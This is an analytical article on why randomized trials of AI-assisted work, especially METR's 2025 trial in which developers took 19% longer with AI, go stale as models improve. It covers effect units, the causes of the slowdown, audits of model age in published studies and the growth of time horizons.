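# External validity and staleness of field trials of fast-improving AI systems

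## What a productivity trial measures and what a forecaster needs to know

A field trial of an AI system is a study of people using the system on real work or in a real workplace, usually with participants randomly assigned to work with or without AI. Researchers use it to estimate how much faster people work with AI, or how much more they get done. They have run trials with software developers, customer service staff, law students and many others. Forecasters of AI progress use the results as a check on benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems on which AI companies score their models, because a high score is a poor guide to what happens when people use a model at work.

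A productivity trial tests particular models with particular people and tasks at one time. Recruiting participants, running the study and writing it up takes months. AI companies release stronger models in that time, so the tools in a newly published trial are often no longer the best available. External validity is the extent to which a result carries over to people, tasks and tools outside the study, and staleness is the loss of external validity as time passes.

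### How a trial arrives at its number

It is misleading to compare the tasks developers did with an AI coding tool against those they did without it, because developers use the tool when they expect it to help. Random assignment prevents this by leaving the choice to chance. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the trial in which AI slowed developers down, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had participants list real tasks, then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether each task allowed AI. If it didn't, developers had to work without generative AI. Over enough tasks, chance spreads the hard ones and the ones suited to AI about evenly between the two groups, so any difference in the averages too large to be due to chance comes from the AI. Other trials randomly assign people instead of tasks. Both designs are randomised controlled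 trials (RCTs).

In most such trials, the treatment is permission to use AI. A developer who has access to a model but ignores it still counts in the AI group, so the estimate combines the tool's effect with how often people use it. The measured effect is also always relative to some older set of tools. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of this kind, one of whom pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

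Researchers must then choose an outcome to measure. Some trials measure completion time, and others count lines of code or pull requests (bundles of changes that a developer submits for review). Becker and colleagues object that AI can raise those counts without more work getting done, for instance when it writes wordier code or when developers split one job into several pull requests.

A productivity trial produces an estimate with a confidence interval. If researchers repeated the trial many times, a fixed share of these intervals, usually 95%, would contain the true effect. METR, the research organisation behind the Becker trial, began a second trial in August 2025. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who took part in both trials now needed 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. This interval includes zero, so the data are compatible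 with no effect and also with a very large one. METR considers its data weaker than even this wide interval suggests, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and did not take part.

Asking people how much AI helps them is far cheaper than running a trial, and the answers are up to date. The median respondent to a May survey by METR (2026) reported working at 3 times the speed and getting 1.4 to 2 times the value from their work. But people judge this badly. The developers in Becker and colleagues' trial believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had added 19%. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group in the survey, and METR suspects they had that gap in mind. A forecaster therefore often has to choose between a current figure of doubtful accuracy and a more reliable one about older tools.

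### Units and signs

Becker and colleagues express their result as a change in completion time:

change in completion time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative change in completion time means the work got faster, so −18% is a speedup and +19% is a slowdown.

Uplift is time without AI divided by time with AI, the factor by which AI raises what a person gets done. If the change in completion time is c, uplift is 1 ÷ (1 + c). For a task that takes 18% less time, c is −0.18 and uplift is 1 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.22. METR's interval of −38% to +9% corresponds to an uplift from 1.61 down to 0.92. The +19% slowdown is an uplift of 0.84.

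Published work uses "speedup" loosely. Becker and colleagues admit to "a mild abuse of language" in calling a reduction in time a speedup, and METR's February update has the phrase "speedup of -18%", which read literally is a slowdown. In a note on task substitution, also from May, METR (2026) writes uplift as a percentage gain, with a plus sign for faster work. An engineer whose eight-hour day of work now takes six hours has an uplift of +33%, but the change in completion time is −25%. The two percentages are close in size for small effects but diverge quickly as effects grow. An 80% cut in time makes work five times as fast, which is an uplift of +400%.

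Averaging uplifts across tasks can also make an overall slowdown look like a gain. If AI halves the time for one hour-long task and doubles it for another, the two uplifts are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. But the two tasks together take two hours without AI and two and a half with it, an uplift of 0.8.

### Whether a result holds elsewhere, and later

A study has internal validity if it correctly measured the effect for the people, tasks and tools it tested. Random assignment provides most of this validity, but it doesn't prevent people in the no-AI condition from using a chatbot anyway. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected such cheating to be much more common than in drug trials, where the control group usually has no way to get the drug.

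The standard account of external validity comes from Shadish, Cook and Campbell's textbook *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (2002). The issue, as quoted from the book in EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, is "whether a causal relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes". In an AI trial, the persons may be veterans or newcomers, and the setting may be a huge old codebase or an empty one. The treatment is one model in one editor, and the outcome may be hours spent or quality.

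*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a literature review, puts productivity gains at roughly 20–60% in controlled experiments but 15–30% in field experiments. The two groups of studies differ in more than setting, so the gap does not isolate the effect of moving into a workplace, but it is a reason not to assume that a laboratory figure will hold in an office.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template for limiting a claim to what a trial tested. The claim should state the population and task, the kind of AI access, the effect with its interval, the comparison and the study period, and leave anything broader to further evidence. Stated this way, METR's result is roughly that, among ten experienced open-source developers working on tasks they had submitted themselves, permission to use the AI tools of late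 2025 changed completion time by −18% (−38% to +9%) compared with working without generative AI. Readers need a separate argument to apply that result to other developers or to the models on sale today.

*Knowledge Decays*, by the political scientist Kevin Munger (2019), addresses the second of those steps most directly. It defines temporal validity as external validity where the target setting is in the future, and Munger argues that the target setting is always in the future. Larger samples do not solve the problem, because the future contains conditions that no past study could have included. Munger gives the example of censorship, which governments could use to shape the news in their favour until enough people had camera phones and internet access. More data from earlier years would not have helped, because nobody had a smartphone then.

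The timing of a study can cause large errors even when the technology is not changing. In *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, Rosenzweig and Udry (2019) studied farmers' returns on planting-time investments in India and Ghana. Returns depended so heavily on the year's rainfall that an estimate from a single year had only a 5% chance of falling within 30 percentage points of the expected return. The confidence intervals in single-year studies were much too narrow because they allowed only for sampling error.

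Rainfall varies around an average, and long records show how widely. AI models mostly get better and do not return to an average, so a forecaster can often guess the direction in which an old trial is off but has no comparable record for estimating by how much.

Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) show in *TEA-Time* that past trials establish little about a treatment's effect at another date without further assumptions. If different treatments need not share any pattern of change over time, the old data are compatible with any effect at the new date. Assuming that change is gradual limits the possible effects, but the range can still be wide. If average outcomes can drift by at most L per month and the nearest trial of the treatment is Δ months away, the range is at least 2LΔ wide. If the outcome is the share of tasks people finish, and it can drift by up to 2 percentage points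 a month, a year-old trial leaves a range of at least 48 points.

To get a usable answer, Parikh and colleagues assume that time scales the effects of all treatments in the same way, and they estimate that scaling from other trials. The assumption is plausible for seasonal shopping but, by their own account, less plausible when each treatment changes in its own way. An AI tool that its maker keeps replacing is an especially clear example of such a treatment.

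*Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, a reply to a later article by Munger, argues that his gloomier conclusions may be too pessimistic about research practice. That seems right for a forecaster who is willing to state assumptions about what has changed since a trial. Stating them requires being clear about which quantity the forecast needs.

### Three quantities under one name

"The productivity effect of AI" can mean the average effect on the workers in a trial, which is what the trial estimates. It can also mean the effect for practised users of today's best model, and people sometimes use it for what a model can do alone. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that readers conflate "how good are people at using AIs for this task right now?" with how well people would do after a few more years of practice, and wished studies would distinguish the two.

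Even at the time of a trial, some people can get a much larger speedup than the average. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data from METR's second trial. The average speedup was 6%, compared with 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large saving and 25% for the developer who gained most.

The gap between how well a model performs alone and how much it helps a person is harder to see. METR's best-known measure of solo performance is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR (2026) warned in a January post that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can hand over every shorter task, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Estimating a speedup from a horizon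 also requires knowing how long people spend prompting the model, waiting for it and checking its output.

The same model can speed up a developer or slow them down, depending on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a developer 120 minutes by hand, and a model working alone gets it right half the time. The developer spends 10 minutes writing the prompt, 10 waiting and 20 checking, and does the whole job by hand if the model has failed. The average is 40 + 0.5 × 120 = 100 minutes, 17% less than by hand. If the code is intricate and checking takes 60 minutes, the average becomes 80 + 0.5 × 120 = 140 minutes, 17% more.

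An employer deciding whether to buy a tool for staff similar to the trial's participants wants the trial's average effect. Forecasters of AI progress mostly want to know how much AI already speeds up the research that produces the next models, which is done by practised users with the newest tools. They also want to know when models could do that research without people, which depends on what a model can do alone. The trial's average helps answer both questions, but only after a series of adjustments.

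### What the measured effect depends on

It helps to write the result of a trial as a function:

measured effect = f(model, scaffold, user skill, task mix, workers, study length)

The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, files and memory and runs it in a loop. A trial measures f for one set of inputs, but the forecaster needs its value for another. A difference in any of the six inputs can make the trial's figure too high or too low for the forecast.

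| Input | The trial's figure is too low if… | The trial's figure is too high if… |
|---|---|---|
| Model | companies have since released stronger models | the model now refuses more requests, or the users of interest have a cheaper one |
| Scaffold | participants had a chat window and users now have agents that run and test code | researchers set up the tools with more care than a workplace would |
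| User skill | participants were still learning the tool | participants had training that the users of interest lack |
| Task mix | the trial left out jobs that people now hand to AI | the tasks were short and self-contained and the real work is not |
| Workers | the keenest AI users stayed away | participants were novices and the forecast concerns experts |
| Study length | the trial ended before good habits formed | the trial ended before the cost of repairing poor AI output came due |

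The right-hand column matters even though models have been improving so fast. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed was planning a cybersecurity study when a publicly available model began refusing requests after an update. Over 70% of the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, on which novices tend to gain most. A forecaster who applies those results to experts on messy projects could easily overestimate the gains, even with a better model.

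A larger trial gives a more precise estimate, but it doesn't reduce the difference between the conditions it tested and the conditions the forecaster is asking about. Doubling the number of tasks, for example, narrows the confidence interval by about 30%.

A forecaster also cannot correct the inputs one at a time and multiply the corrections, because the inputs affect one another. A stronger model may add little for someone who pastes snippets into a chat window but a lot for someone running an agent. Better tools also change the work people choose. The engineer in METR's note starts with four documents and four pull requests a day, each taking an hour, and AI halves the time for a pull request. The uplift on the original day's work is 33%. The engineer then uses the saved time to write eight pull requests instead of four, and the uplift on the new day's work is 50%, even though the model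 and the engineer are the same.

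## The 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced developers

METR published the Becker trial in July 2025. In it, 16 software developers completed 246 real tasks, and they took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI. The result applies to the AI tools available from February to June 2025. Developers finished most of the tasks in February and March, before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus.

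### Developers, tasks and tools

To find developers who already knew their code well, METR recruited through professional contacts, online forums and emails to frequent contributors to popular open-source repositories (a repository holds a project's code). Of the 51 people who filled in a survey, METR chose about 20, and 16 supplied the final data. It excluded the work of one developer who had extensively broken the ban on AI.

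The 16 developers had worked on their repositories for five years on average. The projects included the machine-learning library scikit-learn and GHC, a compiler for the Haskell language. A typical repository was about ten years old and had over a million lines of code, and its reviewers held contributions to high standards.

Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, splitting long jobs into tasks of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before METR randomly assigned it to one of those conditions by a simulated coin flip. Of the completed tasks, 136 allowed AI and 110 did not. Developers could use any tool they liked, or none, on tasks that allowed AI, and could still use search engines on the rest.

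METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Becker and colleagues considered a bonus for each finished task, but feared that developers would split up their work or lower their standards to earn more.

Most participants worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. METR supplied Pro subscriptions and trained each developer in a half-hour call. The most common models were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These were close to the best available at the time, which is partly why the software engineer Goedecke (2025), in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, rated the trial above the many studies that still used GPT-4o or older models.

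### How the logged hours became +19%

Developers logged their active working time on each task, including any changes a reviewer asked for. The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but developers had also expected those tasks to be harder. They had forecast that, without AI, those tasks would take 116 minutes on average and the tasks in the no-AI condition would take 106. A gap of that size easily arises by chance with this many tasks, but it inflates the 34% figure.

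To allow for it, Becker and colleagues fitted a regression:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the task allowed AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. β is the average difference in log time between tasks that allowed AI and tasks that didn't, given the same forecast. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment could not have influenced the forecasts. The change in completion time is exp(β) − 1, which is +19% for a β of about 0.17. METR's 95% interval is +2% to +39%.

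About three quarters of the developers were slower with AI. The estimates for individual developers are very rough, since some completed only a handful of tasks.

Hardly anyone predicted the slowdown. The developers' own forecasts implied that AI would cut completion time by 24%. METR also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered them money for accuracy. The experts had read a description of the projects and knew how much experience the participants had with AI tools. On average, the economists predicted a 39% reduction in time and the machine-learning experts 38%.

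The developers greatly overestimated AI's benefit across the board, but their forecasts were reasonably good in other respects. Their time estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. They also had some idea of where AI would help. It did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell.

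### Why the work took longer

The AI slowed developers even though they were free to ignore it. To find out why, Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes using surveys, interviews, screen recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found support for five, unclear evidence on ten and evidence against six.

Over-optimism, the first of the five factors, explains why developers kept using a tool that slowed them down. Even after the trial, they believed it had helped.

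AI also slowed developers more on kinds of task they already knew well. It could help a lot on unfamiliar tasks. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change, thought a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI.

The size and complexity of the repositories made the work harder for the models. One developer reported that an AI's attempt at a large code reorganisation "introduced as many errors as it fixed". Much of what developers knew about these projects was also unwritten, so the models lacked context such as which odd-looking lines had to stay because older software depended on them.

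The remaining cause is that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions that Cursor generated. All of them said they had to modify AI-written code, and 56% often had to make major changes.

The screen recordings show where some of the time went. Labellers watched 143 hours of video, 29% of all the hours worked, and recorded what the developer was doing to within about ten seconds. After removing faulty recordings, cases of cheating and videos that did not match the reported times, the researchers had 84 hours covering 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and were idle somewhat more often. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4% waiting for the model, and additional time writing prompts.

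Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, an early review of the trial, concluded from these figures that developers saved less time on coding and research than they spent on prompting, waiting and reviewing. But the labellers started with the shorter videos, so many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from the breakdown. The breakdown fairly shows how AI changed the way developers spent their time on short tasks, but it cannot account for the full 19% slowdown.

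The evidence for each cause is weak. The trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably, and developers rated their familiarity with tasks only in its second half. Nate Rush, who led the trial with Becker, warned readers against choosing the one cause that appealed to them. The programmer Simon Willison quoted this warning on his blog and agreed with it, but still picked familiarity with the code.

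The mix of causes matters to a forecaster because some should fade sooner than others. A better model writes more reliable code, so a slowdown due mostly to unreliable code could disappear within a release or two. If the main cause was developers' five years of experience with a project, which they keep when a new model comes out, the result might last longer for veterans, but it would never have applied to newcomers. The trial cannot establish how much each cause contributed.

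Most of the ten unclear causes concern how people used the tools or what they did with them. For example, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on tasks with AI, so they may have taken longer because they did more. But the difference was not statistically significant, and developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the rest. The researchers told Newman that when they read the code, they saw at most a slight tendency towards more tests and comments. Other unclear causes include inexperience with Cursor and the small amount of computation it drew from the models.

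### Whether the measurement was sound

The trial had only sixteen developers, which is a small sample. Recht (2025), a long-standing critic of error bars in AI papers, read the appendix and judged the trial's error bars to be "made up". He thinks such error bars have little use outside settings with clear regulatory rules.

The interval depends on what the researchers treat as random. Becker and colleagues mainly treat the 16 developers as fixed and allow for chance in the tasks and their assignment. When they also resampled the developers, the interval became somewhat wider. Its lower end is only two percentage points above zero, so it would not take much widening to include no effect.

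The trial gives much stronger evidence against the developers' forecasts than for a slowdown. On the regression's log scale, the standard error is about 0.08, which puts zero about 2.2 standard errors below the estimate and the 24% saving that developers expected more than five below it. A reader who doubts the slowdown should still accept that AI did not speed these developers up by anything close to 24%.

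The developers also reported their own times, which could have biased the result because they wrongly believed that AI had made them faster. But logging hours is easier than guessing how long a task would have taken under other conditions. If their belief did bias the logs, they probably reported too little time on the tasks with AI, which would hide part of the slowdown. The researchers checked the logs against the length of the screen recordings and found almost the same effect.

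They made similar checks for several other possible flaws:

| Possible flaw | Check | Change in completion time |
|---|---|---|
| Developers misreported their hours | Use the length of screen recordings instead | +25% (+24% from reported hours on the same tasks) |
| About 12% of tasks had no review by the end of the trial | Add an hour of review work to those tasks in one group and none in the other, then swap | +14% and +23% |
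| Developers left some assigned tasks unfinished | Keep only developers with no such tasks | +21% |
| Some developers had to switch to an unfamiliar editor | Keep only those who used similar editors with and without AI | +24% |
| METR assigned 25 early tasks by a different random method | Leave those tasks out | +20% |

Every check still gives a slowdown, but they all use the same developers and tasks, so they cannot test whether the sample was unusual by chance.

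The participants also knew when they were using AI, because the trial could not be blinded. They might have worked harder without AI to prove that they could outperform it. Newman points out that such an effect should fade as the novelty does, and the slowdown did not shrink during the trial. This is evidence against the explanation, though not decisive, because someone could keep up the extra effort for a few weeks.

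Developers may also have used AI too much because they knew they were in an experiment. In the exit survey, developers who did 119 of the tasks said they had been experimenting with AI, those who did another 57 said they had used it as much as possible, and those who did only 70 said they had used it as they normally would. AI slowed this last group less, but it did not speed them up. Becker and colleagues found no clear pattern in these differences and list overuse among the unclear causes, though it could well explain part of the 19% slowdown.

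Developers also chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. If they did the no-AI tasks while fresh and left the AI-allowed ones for the evening, AI would look worse than it was. No participant reported doing this, but the researchers could not rule it out.

Cheating is a smaller concern. Labellers found AI use in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where AI was not allowed, and no AI use in 16% of recordings of tasks where it was allowed. Both make the two groups more alike, so they would normally shrink an effect and are unlikely to have created the slowdown.

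Together, the checks make it likely that AI slowed these developers down on these tasks, but the size of the slowdown is much less certain. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions that an economist also replicated the statistical analysis.

### What the authors claimed and what others reported

Becker and colleagues used a table to list conclusions that their evidence does not support. They do not claim that AI fails to speed up most software developers, or people in other lines of work. They also leave open whether better prompting, better scaffolds or much more practice would have produced a speedup with the same models. They thought AI might well bring large gains on small new projects and in unfamiliar code.

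The trial's researchers were especially cautious about applying their result to later models. Early evaluations suggested that an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to tasks from these repositories by itself, but left out documentation and important tests. The researchers wrote that if progress continued at the same pace, developers in the same setting might soon see a significant speedup.

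METR expected people to overgeneralise the result. In a post about its communication strategy, METR (2025) said it had considered playing down the slowdown and leading with the finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them, which it thought was statistically stronger and more likely to hold elsewhere. But the slowdown was a real result, and it was in tension with METR's own research on how quickly AI was improving. Staff worried that playing it down would let their own views distort the evidence. They therefore stated the slowdown in the main chart's title and fitted as much context as they could into the title and subtitle, since many people would see nothing else.

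Some of the press kept that context. In the coverage that METR lists, Reuters referred to "some experienced software developers" and TechCrunch said the tools may not speed up every developer. Other accounts dropped it. The blog post *No Satisfaction* (2025), published about a week after the paper, summarized it as "claiming that using AI lowers developers' productivity", without saying which developers or which AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* did address the age of the tools. It said the results came from Claude 3.5 when Claude 4 already existed, although the developers used Claude 3.7 more often.

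People kept citing the 19% figure as the tools changed. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026), a blog post from March, complains that people who liked the result used it to mock AI hype, while people who disliked it attacked the method. It adds that almost nobody noticed that the researchers had expected the result to go out of date.

In July 2026, a year after the trial's publication, the Chinese portal Sina reported the result as news under the headline *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), roughly "AI code-writing cuts developers' efficiency by 19%". Most of the work measured in the trial was by then more than 15 months old, but the headline gives no date. It also applies the figure to developers in general, although the summary mentions experienced open-source developers. The arithmetic is slightly wrong too, because someone who takes 19% longer over each task gets 16%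 less done per hour.

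## How old the tested models are when results appear

Model age is the time from the release of the newest model a study tested to the study's publication. When METR published its slowdown trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer of the two models that developers used most, was about four and a half months old. Model age is higher for most trials, and often exceeds a year for those published in journals.

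### Where the months go

A trial begins to age before anyone takes part in it. Researchers have to write a protocol, get ethical approval and often persuade an employer to install the tool, and they can do little of this without choosing a tool first. They then recruit participants, collect data for weeks or months, analyse it and write it up. At that point they can post a preprint, a version released ahead of peer review. If they wait for a journal instead, review takes further months. The delays add up:

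model age = age of the model when chosen + recruiting + data collection + analysis and writing + journal review

Suppose a model is three months old when researchers choose it, recruiting takes three months, data collection four, and analysis and writing three. The model would be 13 months old when the preprint appears, and 22 months old at journal publication if review takes another nine months.

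Those durations are invented but plausible. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) estimates that randomised trials take one to two years from design to publication, while AI companies replace a family of models every six to nine months. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a study of thousands of papers that test language models, uses 180 days as the typical wait between submission and publication.

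Some trials let participants switch to models released during the trial, as the developers in METR's trial could. The tested models are then newer when results appear, but the estimate averages over several models. If participants did most of their work with older models, the age of the newest one can make the study look more current than it is.

People keep citing results after publication, as the tested models get older. When Sina ran its headline about the slowdown, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 17 months old. Literature reviews add further delay. In medicine, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the models named in reviews were about ten months older than those in empirical papers published at the same time.

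Readers often cannot tell how old the evidence is. Of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could process, only 18.4% gave the date of testing. They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

### What audits of published studies found

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) measured model age directly for 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The studies evaluate AI in areas such as clinical decisions, education, coding and social behaviour, and are not limited to productivity trials.

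The median model age was 281 days, and the middle half of the studies fell between 75 and 478 days. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model family already had a public successor. Only three studies had clearly rerun some of their tests on a successor, and a fourth had added a newer model late on.

Journals cause only part of the delay. One article appeared three days after its acceptance, when the newest model tested was already about 287 days old. In three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models tested were 455 to 722 days old.

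Iacono chose the 40 studies for variety, not at random, used an AI model to help find them, and coded them without a second person checking. The medians therefore can't be generalized to the whole field. However, Iacono published the coding for each study, so anyone can check it.

Larger samples also show long delays. Bin Tareaf and colleagues searched a medical database for work on language models and could calculate the model's age when results appeared for 5,775 records. The average age rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in spring 2026. The median age was 21 months for randomised trials and three months for preprints.

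They attribute the difference to the researchers' choice of model, not the length of trials. Of the randomised trials, 62% tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still under development, randomised trials used models no older than those in other studies, although this group included only 22 trials.

This is weaker evidence for their explanation than it looks. A team that chose GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when it was current, and published in 2025 would count as having tested a discontinued family. Slow trials are more likely to end up in the discontinued group because their models have more time to be discontinued, so comparing the groups cannot distinguish a poor choice of model from a long study.

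The choice of model still matters, because many researchers start with one that is already behind. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the best model in each of 12,668 papers with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. In about 5% of the papers from 2026, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older.

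Most papers give no test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that stated a date, the median gap was lower, at 3.52 points. Those dates are more reliable, but researchers who report them may also choose their models more carefully. The study did not establish that papers with unfavourable conclusions about AI tested weaker models than papers with favourable ones.

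### Six well-known productivity trials

Most of the productivity trials still cited tested models that people would no longer choose. Alex Imas keeps a running list of such studies in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026) and warns that its dates are publication dates, which may be long after the work was done.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a software firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Peng and colleagues timed programmers who wrote a small web server with or without GitHub Copilot. Cui and colleagues combined three randomised trials of Copilot that together included nearly 5,000 developers. Noy and Zhang gave 444 professionals writing tasks and let some use ChatGPT. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a trial of GPT-4 with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group.

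| Study | Tool | Data collected | Published | A leading model by then | Effect at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Assistant based on the GPT-3 family | 2020–21 | April 2023 (working paper), 2025 (journal) | GPT-4, then o1 | 14–15% more issues resolved per hour |
| Peng and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | May–June 2022 | February 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 55.8% less time on one coding task |
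| Noy and Zhang | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | Early 2023 | July 2023 | GPT-4 | Time down by 0.8 standard deviations, quality up by 0.4 |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | GPT-4 | Mid-2023 | September 2023 | GPT-4 | 25.1% faster on tasks that suited the model |
| Cui and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | Trials began in 2022 and 2023 | September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% more pull requests completed |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February–June 2025 | July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 19% more time per task |

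The customer-support study has the longest delay. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in June 2020, so the model family was almost three years old when the working paper appeared and well over four when the journal published it. The agents used the assistant before ChatGPT was released.

Only the consultants' trial tested a model that was still among the best at publication. GPT-4 was six months old by then, older than Claude 3.7 Sonnet was when METR published, but no company had released anything clearly better. Iacono therefore distinguishes a model's calendar age from the number of releases since, and both from changes to the tools around the model. Copilot, for example, has kept its name since 2022 but has gone from completing lines of code to running agents that carry out whole tasks, so a new trial would test a very different treatment from the one in the table.

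A recently published study may have tested an older model. Imas's list includes a 2026 study by Cruces and colleagues, who gave Argentine adults an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released in April 2025, at least eight months before the study appeared. The range of models tested is also narrow. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that most experiments on AI and work used GPT-based models, including Copilot, and that few used Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek.

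### How far models move in that time

The same delay matters more when models are improving faster. METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how much they improve. If the horizon of the best models doubles every T days, then during the delay it grows by

growth factor = 2^(model age ÷ T)

Estimates of T have fallen over the years. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR revised its measurements in early 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth under the revised measure at about tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 110 days. A T of 122 days, or four months, lies halfway between the last two estimates. Applied to Iacono's medians, these doubling times give the following growth factors:

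| Doubling time | Preprints (56 days) | All 40 studies (281 days) | Journal articles (395 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 135 days | 1.3 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| 122 days | 1.4 | 4.9 | 9.4 |
| 110 days | 1.4 | 5.9 | 12 |

At a doubling every 122 days, the length of tasks that the best models can handle grows more than ninefold between the tested model's release and the publication of a typical journal article. If the tested model wasn't among the best at its release, the gap between it and the best models at publication is even wider.

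The older doubling times apply to older trials. The customer-support working paper appeared about 1,030 days after the release of GPT-3. With a doubling time (T) of 210 days, the growth factor over that period is about 30.

Even 110 days may now be too long. In a November report, METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). At double the earlier pace, a nine-month delay covers as much progress as an 18-month delay did before.

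That acceleration may not apply to every kind of work. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can easily train models on the results. A trial with programmers may therefore go out of date sooner than one with customer-service staff or managers.

The growth factor is more reliable than the horizons it is based on, because an error that makes every horizon too long by the same proportion cancels out when one horizon is divided by another. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.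 If T is 10% shorter or longer than 122 days, the factor for journal articles becomes 12 or 7.7. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR tended to time stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

METR also finds it increasingly hard to measure the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set has few very long tasks, and METR had to estimate the human time for many of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) again reported fast improvement and growing difficulty in measuring it.

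### Why a longer horizon is not the same gain in productivity

A growth factor of 9.4 does not mean that the newer model is 9.4 times as capable, let alone that it makes people 9.4 times as productive. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that the tenfold increase from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no available measure has units that always represent the same amount of improvement.

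METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR measures a task's length by the time a new hire or freelancer would need, not the time someone who already knows the project would need. The developers in the slowdown trial had five years' experience with their projects, so a task METR would count as two hours long might have taken them much less.

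Time horizons measured on real work can be far shorter than extrapolated ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published for work inside their own companies. For early September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. However, instead of a METR measurement, Naam used a reconstruction from Epoch index scores, which may exaggerate the gap.

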